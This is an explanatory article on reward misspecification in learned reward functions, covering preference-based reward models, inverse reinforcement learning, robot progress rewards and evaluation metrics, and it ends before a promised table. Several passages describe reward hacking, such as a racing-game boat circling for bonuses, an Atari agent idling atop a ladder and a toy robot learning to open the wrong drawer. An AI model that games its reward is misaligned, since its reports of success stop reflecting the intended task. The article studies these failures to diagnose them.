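# Reward misspecification in learned reward functions and its effect on policy learning

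## What is a learned reward function, and how can it be wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score, called the reward. A learned reward function, or reward model, is a second program that supplies this score. Engineers train it on behaviour that people have performed, compared or labelled, and then use it to score behaviour that nobody has reviewed. Reward models are used to train robot arms from camera images and to train chatbots. When the scores don't reflect how well the first program does the intended task, that program may learn slowly, learn nothing, or learn the wrong behaviour.

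At each step the learner observes a state (for a robot arm, its joint angles and camera images) and takes an action (a movement). The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action. After each action comes a reward, and the rewards of one attempt add up to the discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of one that arrives at once. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return, and training looks for a policy with a high value. Robotics researchers often simplify matters by giving one reward for a whole attempt, a practice that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, describe as standard in many applications.

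Training repeats a loop of three steps. First, the policy makes a batch of attempts, called rollouts. Next, the reward function, which is the only part of the loop that refers to the task, scores them. The policy is then updated so that actions that led to above-average returns become more likely and the rest become less likely.

### Where learned rewards come from

The rules of a video game supply a reward, but for most other tasks somebody has to write one, which is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Even a game's own score can reward the wrong behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing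 Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a racing game in which the boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

A success signal, 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, avoids some of this but often gives the learner too little information. The usual remedy is to add rewards for intermediate steps. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this tends to reward behaviour that merely accompanies success. On a physical robot, even the success signal requires labour, because a person has to watch and label each attempt.

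Inverse reinforcement learning instead learns a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of people or scripted controllers doing the task. It searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour scores well against the alternatives. This requires somebody who can do the task, which is hard with a robot that has many joints and a very non-human body. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Many different reward functions also fit the same demonstrations.

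Judging is often easier than doing, so a second approach relies on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from pairwise preferences. Given a reward model r̂ and two clips σ¹ and σ², it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

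$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(\sigma^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(\sigma^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(\sigma^2_t)}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of a clip. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r̂ until these predictions fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Language-model developers typically use the same formula with two answers to one prompt in place of two clips, as Razin, Wang and colleagues explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). The language model is then the policy, and a whole answer plays the part of the action.

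General-purpose reward models for robot arms mostly learn from labels on video. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) took successful demonstrations and gave frame t of a video with T frames the label t/T, so the halfway frame gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. These labels take almost no work to produce. They trained a network to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the labels, and to output 0 when the video did not match the instruction. The same formula doesn't work for failed attempts, because progress can rise and then fall, as when a gripper lifts a cup and drops it, and somebody would have to mark those moments by hand. But a model trained only on successes may give failures high scores, and policy training produces many failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore played part of a successful video backwards with falling labels, which makes a grasp look like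 a drop.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to learn progress and success labels from demonstrations. The model also learns to predict which of two attempts did the task better, so it can learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels. The training set contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

The type of label used to train a reward model affects how well it works for training policies. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on simulated manipulation tasks to predict either success or the degree of progress, then trained policies on each. The learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, while the learned success labels worked much worse. The simulator's reward in that comparison was also a simple success signal, so the difficulty seems to have been in learning such a signal accurately, not in training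 a policy on one.

### Which errors matter

To call a reward wrong, one needs something to compare it with. The ground-truth reward is the reward that expresses the intended task. In a simulator, programmers can compute it from the exact positions of objects; elsewhere human judgement has to stand in for it. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward used in training and the ground-truth reward that changes which behaviour training favours or produces. Regret measures the cost, as the ground-truth value of the best available policy π* minus that of the learned policy:

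$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J_G(\pi^*) - J_G(\pi)$$

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the gap in return between the best and worst policies, so that regrets can be compared across tasks.

Some differences between the learned and true rewards do not change how policies rank. If attempts cannot end early, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). If they can end early, a bonus per step favours slow attempts. Comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine c, because it adds the same amount to both totals in the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking.

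Potential shaping does not change how a reward function ranks policies. An engineer picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole attempt, these terms cancel to leave only −Φ of the starting state, which the policy does not control. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues build on a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistributing reward among the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward fixed. Numerical closeness is therefore a poor guide to whether two reward functions rank policies the same way. For example, multiplying a reward function by a tiny number and by its negative gives two almost equal functions that rank every pair of policies in opposite ways.

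Other differences change which policy is best. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt sorted nine hand-built examples of misspecified rewards into three types. A reward may give the right considerations the wrong weights, for instance when trading off commuting time against hard acceleration in traffic control. It may measure something other than the intended concept, or it may measure the right thing over too narrow a domain.

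Leaving something out of a reward function is not always harmful, though. Skalse, Howe and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that omits only the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

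Other errors leave the best policy unchanged but make it hard to find. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

### A worked example: the middle drawer

Suppose a robot is told to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. The setting resembles a task in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), but the numbers here are illustrative. The untrained policy opens the middle drawer in 20% of attempts, the upper in 20%, the lower in 10%, and none in the remaining 50%. Each update multiplies the probability of each outcome by e to the power of its score, then rescales the four probabilities so they sum to one. Real algorithms adjust a network's weights instead, but they shift the probabilities in the same general direction.

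| Outcome | Share at start | Ground-truth reward | Shifted model | Model with one wrong entry | Nearly flat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens middle drawer | 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Opens upper drawer | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | **1.2** | 0.50 |
| Opens lower drawer | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Opens nothing | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Success after 10 updates | | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 12% | 23% |

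The shifted model multiplies every probability by the same extra factor, which the rescaling removes, so training runs exactly as it would on the ground-truth reward. The success rate is 40% after one update and 97% after five.

The model with one wrong entry matches the ground truth on three of the four outcomes. Success first rises from 20% to 35% after two updates, because opening either of the two upper drawers scores far above opening nothing. It then falls to 27% after five updates, 12% after ten and 2% after twenty, because the upper drawer scores slightly higher than the other one. Meanwhile, the average learned score rises from 0.44 to about 1.2. The policy that maximises this reward always opens the upper drawer, and its regret is 1, the largest possible here.

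The nearly flat model's scores are in the right order, so the policy that maximises them has no regret. Training with them takes 250 updates to reach the 97% that the ground-truth reward reaches in five. Multiplying the scores by fifty would fix this toy case, but a real reward model's scores also contain errors, which the multiplication would enlarge too.

Reward hacking means gaining reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended task, though researchers differ on exactly what counts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. By this definition, the model with the wrong entry is hackable before training starts, and so are nearly all reward functions. They proved that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they order every policy identically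 or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking by its result. Hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the flawed reward earns less true reward than a base policy. If the base is the untrained policy, the drawer robot is not yet hacking after five updates, when its success rate is 27%, but is hacking after ten, when the rate is 12%. This definition is more useful for judging a particular training run, since almost any learned reward fails the earlier test.

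### Signs of poor policy learning

An engineer with a real robot has no correct scores to check the learned reward against, but several patterns during training can point to a flawed reward.

- Performance does not improve. A reward that scores every likely attempt alike gives the update nothing to work with.
- Performance improves, but very slowly, as under the nearly flat model.
- The learned reward keeps rising while true performance falls. Christiano and colleagues saw a related mismatch in the table-tennis game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same endless rally.
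- Success rises together with one particular failure. If the wrong entry in the table were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the middle drawer would rank first, and yet after five updates the robot would open the middle drawer in 61% of attempts and the upper one in 37%, up from 20% each. Luo and colleagues measured this pattern in actual training runs.
- The reward cannot train a fresh policy. Reward model and policy often learn side by side, and the policy may turn out well even though the reward would not work for anyone else. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze such rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. On a simulated running robot, the longer the original policy had trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it did and the worse its successors did. Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that the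 comparisons came to cover mostly good running, so the reward model had learned little about the clumsy movements with which every new policy begins. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the behaviour a reward model was trained on and the behaviour it has to score.

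## Why do demonstrations not settle what the reward is?

Even with unlimited recordings of a perfect demonstrator, an engineer cannot work out exactly which reward the demonstrator was pursuing. For example, if a reward function gives 1 at every step and attempts cannot end early, every policy earns the same return. The demonstrator's policy is therefore optimal, and so is a policy that never moves. Such reward functions fit any demonstration of any task, and Skalse and Abate (2024) call them trivial in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

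Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the demonstrator outscores every alternative policy by the widest margin, according to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This rules out constant rewards, because their margin is zero. But the method only selects among rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the reward with the widest margin isn't guaranteed to be the demonstrator's own.

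### Many rewards, one behaviour

Potential shaping gives infinitely many other rewards that fit the demonstrations, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged for any function Φ of the state. But the added terms cancel only if the rewards are summed with the same discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate show this with a three-state example in which an agent can go from A to C directly or through B. In the table, which uses illustrative numbers, the second reward function is the first one shaped with γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 10 and a potential of zero elsewhere.

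| | Direct route | A to B | B to C | Detour's return at γ = 0.9 | Detour's return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 9 | −8.8 | 1.08 | 0.64 |

A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the detour under both the original reward and the shaped one, so no number of recordings can distinguish the two. If an engineer then trains a policy with a discount factor of 0.95, the policy takes the detour under the original reward but the direct route under the shaped one.

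A change in how the environment responds to actions can also make two reward functions that fit the same demonstrations favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where each move goes straight ahead or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any step with a rightward component and −1 for any step with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, choosing "right" on the slippery grid earns 1 on average, "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0. Without slipping, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

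This ambiguity does not change which policy is best if the engineer trains the new policy in the demonstrator's environment with the same discount factor. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the usual reason to infer a reward, rather than copy the demonstrator's actions, is to use it in an environment that may be different.

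How much demonstrations can determine about the reward depends on how the expert chooses actions. If the expert chooses with some randomness but favours better actions, its behaviour fixes the reward only up to a potential (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can take any value in situations the expert has no chance of reaching. A finite set of successful demonstrations leaves many more situations uncovered.

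A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals even less about the reward. Recordings of a robot that always opens the middle drawer fit a reward of 0 for the upper drawer as well as they fit a reward of 0.9. In the earlier example, the reward of 0.9 made the robot open the upper drawer more often during training.

Extra knowledge can narrow the range of possible rewards. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward becomes fully identifiable if the engineer knows of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, such as doing nothing in a task where inaction earns no reward. The survey also cites a 2022 proof about demonstrations from several environments. If the environments' dynamics differ enough (formally, if their transition matrices are linearly independent), the learned reward carries over to new environments even though part of it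 remains undetermined.

### What the engineer assumes about the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, an engineer also has to assume something about how people choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes three such assumptions, called behavioural models, that most algorithms rely on. The first two use Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

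- **Optimality.** The person always takes an action with the highest Q\*.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A higher β means that the person picks the best action more often.
- **Maximum causal entropy.** The person maximises the expected discounted sum of R + αH, where H is the entropy of the policy at each step, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The weight α sets how much reward the person gives up for variety. Because this counts variety at later steps too, the person may often take an action that is not the best one.

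Real people fit none of these exactly. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad. An observer who assumed they were playing optimally could conclude that they wanted to land where they crashed.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same recordings cannot determine both the reward and the behavioural model, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, someone who always opens the middle drawer may want it open and choose well, or want it shut and choose as badly as possible.

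In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out when a wrong behavioural model still leads to the right reward. Let f be the assumed model and g the true one, where each turns a reward function into a policy. A person whose reward is R\* follows the policy g(R\*), and the algorithm looks for a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R\*). They call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

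1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also equivalent, so f would work if it were correct.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce for some reward.
4. f and g are not the same.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. How far demonstrations settle the reward depends heavily on which kind of equivalence the engineer needs.

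| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong α |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the condition under which a method that assumes maximum causal entropy behaviour learns a reward with the right optimal policies. The person's behaviour must maximise causal entropy for some reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

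None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions. In the detour example, suppose the demonstrator discounts at 0.9 but the algorithm assumes 0.95. The original and shaped rewards lead to identical behaviour at 0.9, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both. But they favour different routes at 0.95, so that answer must be wrong for at least one of them. This is a practical problem because engineers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely establish which one the demonstrator used.

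In the 2022 analysis, any change in the ranking counted as a failure, however small. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had expected. They measured the error in the reward on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, this error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards. In the detour example, raising Φ(B) from 10 to 100 is enough to make the two rewards disagree at a discount factor of 0.901.

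Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate show this with the pair of tiny, opposite rewards mentioned earlier. Under Boltzmann rationality, both lead to nearly random behaviour, so the two policies look almost the same and a small error can cause one reward to be mistaken for the other. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not help, because adding the same large shaping term to both makes them large without changing the behaviour.

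### Are large errors likely?

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of awkward rewards can break a guarantee. Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a worst case. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, they constructed a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state. The recorded actions are the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

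The construction works by altering the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is not how people's biases work. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude it. Let θ\* be the true parameters of the reward, θ̃ the inferred ones, π\* the person's policy and π̃ the assumed one. They proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

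where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged here over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the largest expected error in the reward.

The bound assumes that a unique reward fits the behaviour best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which limits how a person's choices can respond to changes in the reward, and the constant c measures how strongly this second assumption holds. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues themselves found that strong log-concavity fails even in a simple navigation task.

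Their experiments supported the hopeful view. In three small grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or who cared too much about the near future. In Lunar Lander, they simulated demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game. They also trained a policy to imitate the ten human players, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. In every case, the inferred reward was more accurate when the model of the demonstrator was more accurate, and no small modelling error produced a disastrously wrong reward.

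Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity should hold. They also reject distance between parameters as a measure of error, since rewards that are numerically close can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but it can be very loose. For four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 400, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

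Much of the disagreement is about how many possible rewards the engineer considers. In the experiments, the reward had a single unknown number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad, which ruled out shaping. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and they accept that restricting the set could remove their counterexamples. For instance, if the true reward is known to fall on a single transition, a wrong discount factor no longer matters. A neural network that scores video can represent a very wide range of rewards, so it is closer to the pessimistic case unless its training data or design rules most of them out.

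### A good fit that trains a failing policy

Even the reward that fits the demonstrations best can be the wrong one to train on. In *PAGAR*, Zhou and Li (2023) call a reward function aligned with a task if every policy with a high enough return succeeds and every policy with a low enough return fails. Policies in between may do either. In the later *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) require every acceptable policy to score higher than every unacceptable one. Both definitions are more lenient than requiring a correct ranking of all policies, because the order among acceptable policies does not matter.

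In a small example from 2023, a policy must visit two states, s₂ and s₆, each with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. Its only real choice is the first move, between actions a₁ and a₂, and it succeeds if it picks a₂ with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. The candidate rewards are weighted mixtures of a reward for being in s₂ and a reward for being in s₆. Given the demonstrations, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the s₂ reward. The optimal policy for that reward always picks a₂, so it reaches s₆ less than a quarter of the time and fails.

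PAGAR, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, is Zhou and Li's remedy. Instead of training on the single best-fitting reward, it keeps every reward r that fits the demonstrations to at least some level δ, and looks for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Writing U_r(π) for the expected return of policy π under r, and R_δ for the set of rewards it keeps, the objective is

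$$\min_{\pi_P}\; \max_{r \in R_\delta}\; \Big[\max_{\pi_A} U_r(\pi_A) - U_r(\pi_P)\Big]$$

The protagonist π_P is the policy the engineer wants. The antagonist π_A is a second policy that shows how high a return is possible under the current reward. The bracketed expression is the protagonist's regret under that reward.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Both policies make a batch of attempts.
2. The antagonist trains on the current reward.
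3. The protagonist trains on the same reward, using its own attempts and the antagonist's.
4. The algorithm changes the reward to widen the gap between the two policies, while a penalty keeps the reward close enough to the demonstrations.

In the example, a policy that always picks a₂ has no regret when the reward counts only s₂, but its regret grows once the set includes rewards that also count s₆. The best-fitting reward has a fit score of about 2.8, and PAGAR finds a successful policy for any δ below 1.1.

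The guarantee depends on conditions that an engineer cannot check from demonstrations alone. The set of candidate rewards must include an aligned one, that reward must clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and some policy must do well under all the candidates. If the threshold δ is too high, only the best-fitting reward is left. If it is too low, the set may contain a reward and its negative, and no policy can do well under both. Zhou and Li suggest adjusting δ based on how the trained policies perform, which requires a way to judge success other than the learned reward.

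In small mazes where the agent sees only the area in front of it, PAGAR reached high returns in fewer steps than the imitation methods it was built on, using ten demonstrations or, in some runs, just one. It also outperformed them when the maze differed from the one in the demonstrations. Gains on simulated walking robots were less even. When the methods learned from fixed datasets, the average score over four runs rose from 80.8 to 92.9 on one robot and stayed at 108.4 on another. These results show that PAGAR trains better policies in several settings, but they don't separate the benefit of avoiding misaligned rewards from that of more efficient training.

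### Mistaking a means for an end

People often choose things for the sake of what comes later. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a learned reward treats a means as a goal.

One example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. If it chooses "move" there, it has a probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there, "move" leads to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M, and "stay" keeps the agent where it is. After the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state. Performance is the long-run average reward per step.

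With ε = 0.1 and M = 2, the best policy always moves. The table shows how it divides its time and each state's value, which is the extra reward the agent can eventually expect from starting there instead of in the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Share of time under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 83.3% |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 0.83 | 8.3% |
| Terminal goal | 2 | 1.92 | 8.3% |

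This policy averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.083 per step. Suppose the learned reward equals the value column. Always moving earns an average learned reward of 0.23, while staying at the instrumental goal forever earns 0.83. The policy that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible in this environment.

The standard method of learning from comparisons can produce exactly this reward. Suppose a person compares two clips that both start in the common state, one ending there and the other at the instrumental goal. If the person considered only reward, they would prefer the second clip 27% of the time. If they also consider what is likely to follow, as Marklund and colleagues assume, they prefer it 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, preferences depend only on the reward in the clips, so the learned reward is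 higher for the instrumental goal than for the common state. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In their example, this reward leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.12 for ε = 0.1.

Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues write it as (1 − β)r + βV, where β is the degree of conflation (a different quantity from the β of Boltzmann rationality). They emphasise that even slight conflation can be disastrous, but whether it is depends on ε and M. Their conditions for the worst outcome require β to be above about 0.64 when ε = 0.1 and M = 2, but only above about 0.011 when ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000. The danger is greatest when the real goal is very valuable but the agent can rarely reach it.

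The same values would do no harm as a potential. If V(s′) − V(s) is added to the true reward, the agent gains reward for reaching the instrumental goal but loses the same amount by the time it returns to the common state, so staying put earns nothing extra. The harm comes from adding V itself to the reward at every step. This matters for robot rewards that score progress, because a score for how nearly finished a task is resembles a value more than a reward. If the robot receives that score at every step, it may earn more by staying near the end of the task than by finishing it.

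Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. Marklund and colleagues describe one of these agents playing Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value. But the game has both features they identify as dangerous: the agent cannot return to the goal for more reward, and it can stay at a promising step on the way for any length of time.

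## How is a reward model's fit to demonstrations measured, and what does the score miss?

Engineers usually check a robot's reward model on recordings of successful attempts that they kept out of its training data. The model gives each frame of the video a score. A successful attempt gets closer to completion as it goes on, so the scores should rise. Value order correlation (VOC) measures how consistently they do. If v_t is the score of frame t, and bars denote averages over the video,

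$$\text{VOC} = \frac{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)(t - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (t - \bar t)^2}}$$

Liang and colleagues test their model, Robometer, using the Pearson correlation between score and time, which is 1 when the scores rise in a straight line and −1 when they fall in one. *TOPReward* (2026) and *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use the Spearman correlation instead. It replaces each score with its rank in the video before applying the same formula, so scores that always rise have a correlation of 1, however unevenly they rise. For example, five frames with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.89.

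VOC requires no labelling, because every video comes with its frame numbers. It can also reveal faults in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues gave their model, ReWiND, a successful recording of two robot arms handing over a sponge and scrubbing a plate, and the scores did not follow the task's progress. They suspect the causes were a camera angle that partly hid the sponge and a lack of two-armed robots in the public dataset they had trained on.

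Neither version of VOC depends on the size of the scores. A model whose scores rise from 0.50 to 0.51 over a whole video can have the same VOC as one whose scores rise from 0 to 1.

### A reward that counts frames

Zhang and colleagues cut every video down to 16 evenly spaced frames. Suppose a model ignores the pictures and gives frame t the score t/16. Its VOC is exactly 1 on every demonstration of every task. If the robot reaches for a cup, misses, and moves its empty gripper around until time runs out, the last frame still scores 1, as it would if the robot had picked up the cup. A policy trained on the final score would learn nothing, because every attempt gets the same score.

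The frame counter passes because progress and elapsed time rise together in a successful video. *RoboValue* (2026) separates the two with a test called Cycle-VOC, which plays the recorded frames forwards and then backwards while playback time continues. For example, a cup goes onto a shelf and then comes off again. The test averages two Spearman correlations, one between the model's output and rising progress in the forward half, and the other between its output and falling progress in the reverse half. The frame counter gets 1 in the forward half and −1 in the reverse, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.

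*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model* has a similar check. It plays the whole video backwards, measures how well the scores follow the reversed order (VROC), and combines the two results:

$$\text{VOC-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{VOC} \cdot \text{VROC}}{\text{VOC} + \text{VROC}}$$

A model that scores 0.9 with the frames played forwards and 0.5 with them played backwards gets a combined score of 0.64. Another precaution is to hide the order of the frames from the model. Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts a general-purpose vision-language model for progress scores, shuffles the frames first and puts the scores back in order afterwards.

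Elapsed time is also an imperfect guide to progress within a successful video. *UR-VC* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grasp on a cloth slips, putting wrinkles back in, while a label based on elapsed time keeps rising. After *UR-VC* corrected such labels, 13.4% of frames showed progress going backwards over the next second or two, yet the corrected scores still had a correlation of 0.98 with time. A model that responds to such slips therefore gets a slightly lower VOC than one that ignores them. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) avoids this problem by computing VOC only on clean successes. For recordings in which the robot fumbles and tries again, it tests separately whether the scores drop and then recover.

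### Tests that use other recordings

A video-instruction confusion matrix tests whether the scores depend on the task. The engineer takes successful videos of n different tasks and scores each video under each of the n instructions. This gives a square table M with the matching pairs on its diagonal. Liang and colleagues summarise it by the average share of each column's total that falls on the diagonal:

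$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{M_{jj}}{\sum_i M_{ij}}$$

The result is 1 if every mismatched pair scores 0. With ten tasks, the frame counter gets only 0.1. But every video in the table shows a successful attempt at some task. A frame counter that gave t/16 when the video matched the instruction and 0 otherwise would have a perfect VOC and a perfect confusion matrix, yet it would give a missed grasp the same final score as a completed one.

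Detecting that requires failed attempts at the right task. For their test of rollout ranking, Zhang and colleagues recorded policies at various points in training and sorted the attempts at each task into failures, near-successes and successes, with two recordings of each. They ranked the three groups by average reward and compared this order with the true one, using Spearman's formula

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

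where d is the difference between a group's two ranks and n is the number of groups. With three groups and no ties, a task can only score 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring groups costs half a point.

Liang and colleagues use Kendall's tau instead. They take the final scores of n attempts at a task and count the pairs in the right order (C) and in the wrong order (W):

$$\tau = \frac{C - W}{n(n-1)/2}$$

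If a failure scores 0.6, a partial success 0.4 and a success 0.9, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Ties count as neither right nor wrong, so the frame counter, whose scores are all tied, gets 0. Tau doesn't measure how much the scores differ, so both teams also report the gap between the scores of better and worse attempts.

Robometer can also compare two videos directly. On recordings from robots and scenes outside its training data, it identified the right video 97.6% of the time when the two showed different tasks, but only 82.5% of the time when they differed in quality.

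Lee and colleagues measure accuracy in absolute terms. Their model, RoboReward, gives each whole attempt a score from 1, for no visible change towards the goal, to 5, for meeting every requirement. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the model's scores, p, and the correct ones, c, over N attempts:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{|p_1 - c_1| + |p_2 - c_2| + \dots + |p_N - c_N|}{N}$$

Unlike VOC, mean absolute error (MAE) depends on the size of the scores and can include failures, but it can still overlook mistakes in ranking. Suppose a near miss deserves 4 and a success deserves 5. A model that gives them 3 and 4 has an MAE of 1, and so does a model that gives them 5 and 4, even though the second model ranks the near miss above the success.

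The table shows how the two frame counters do on each test. The MAE row assumes three attempts with correct scores of 1, 3 and 5, and treats a final score of 1 as a 5 out of 5.

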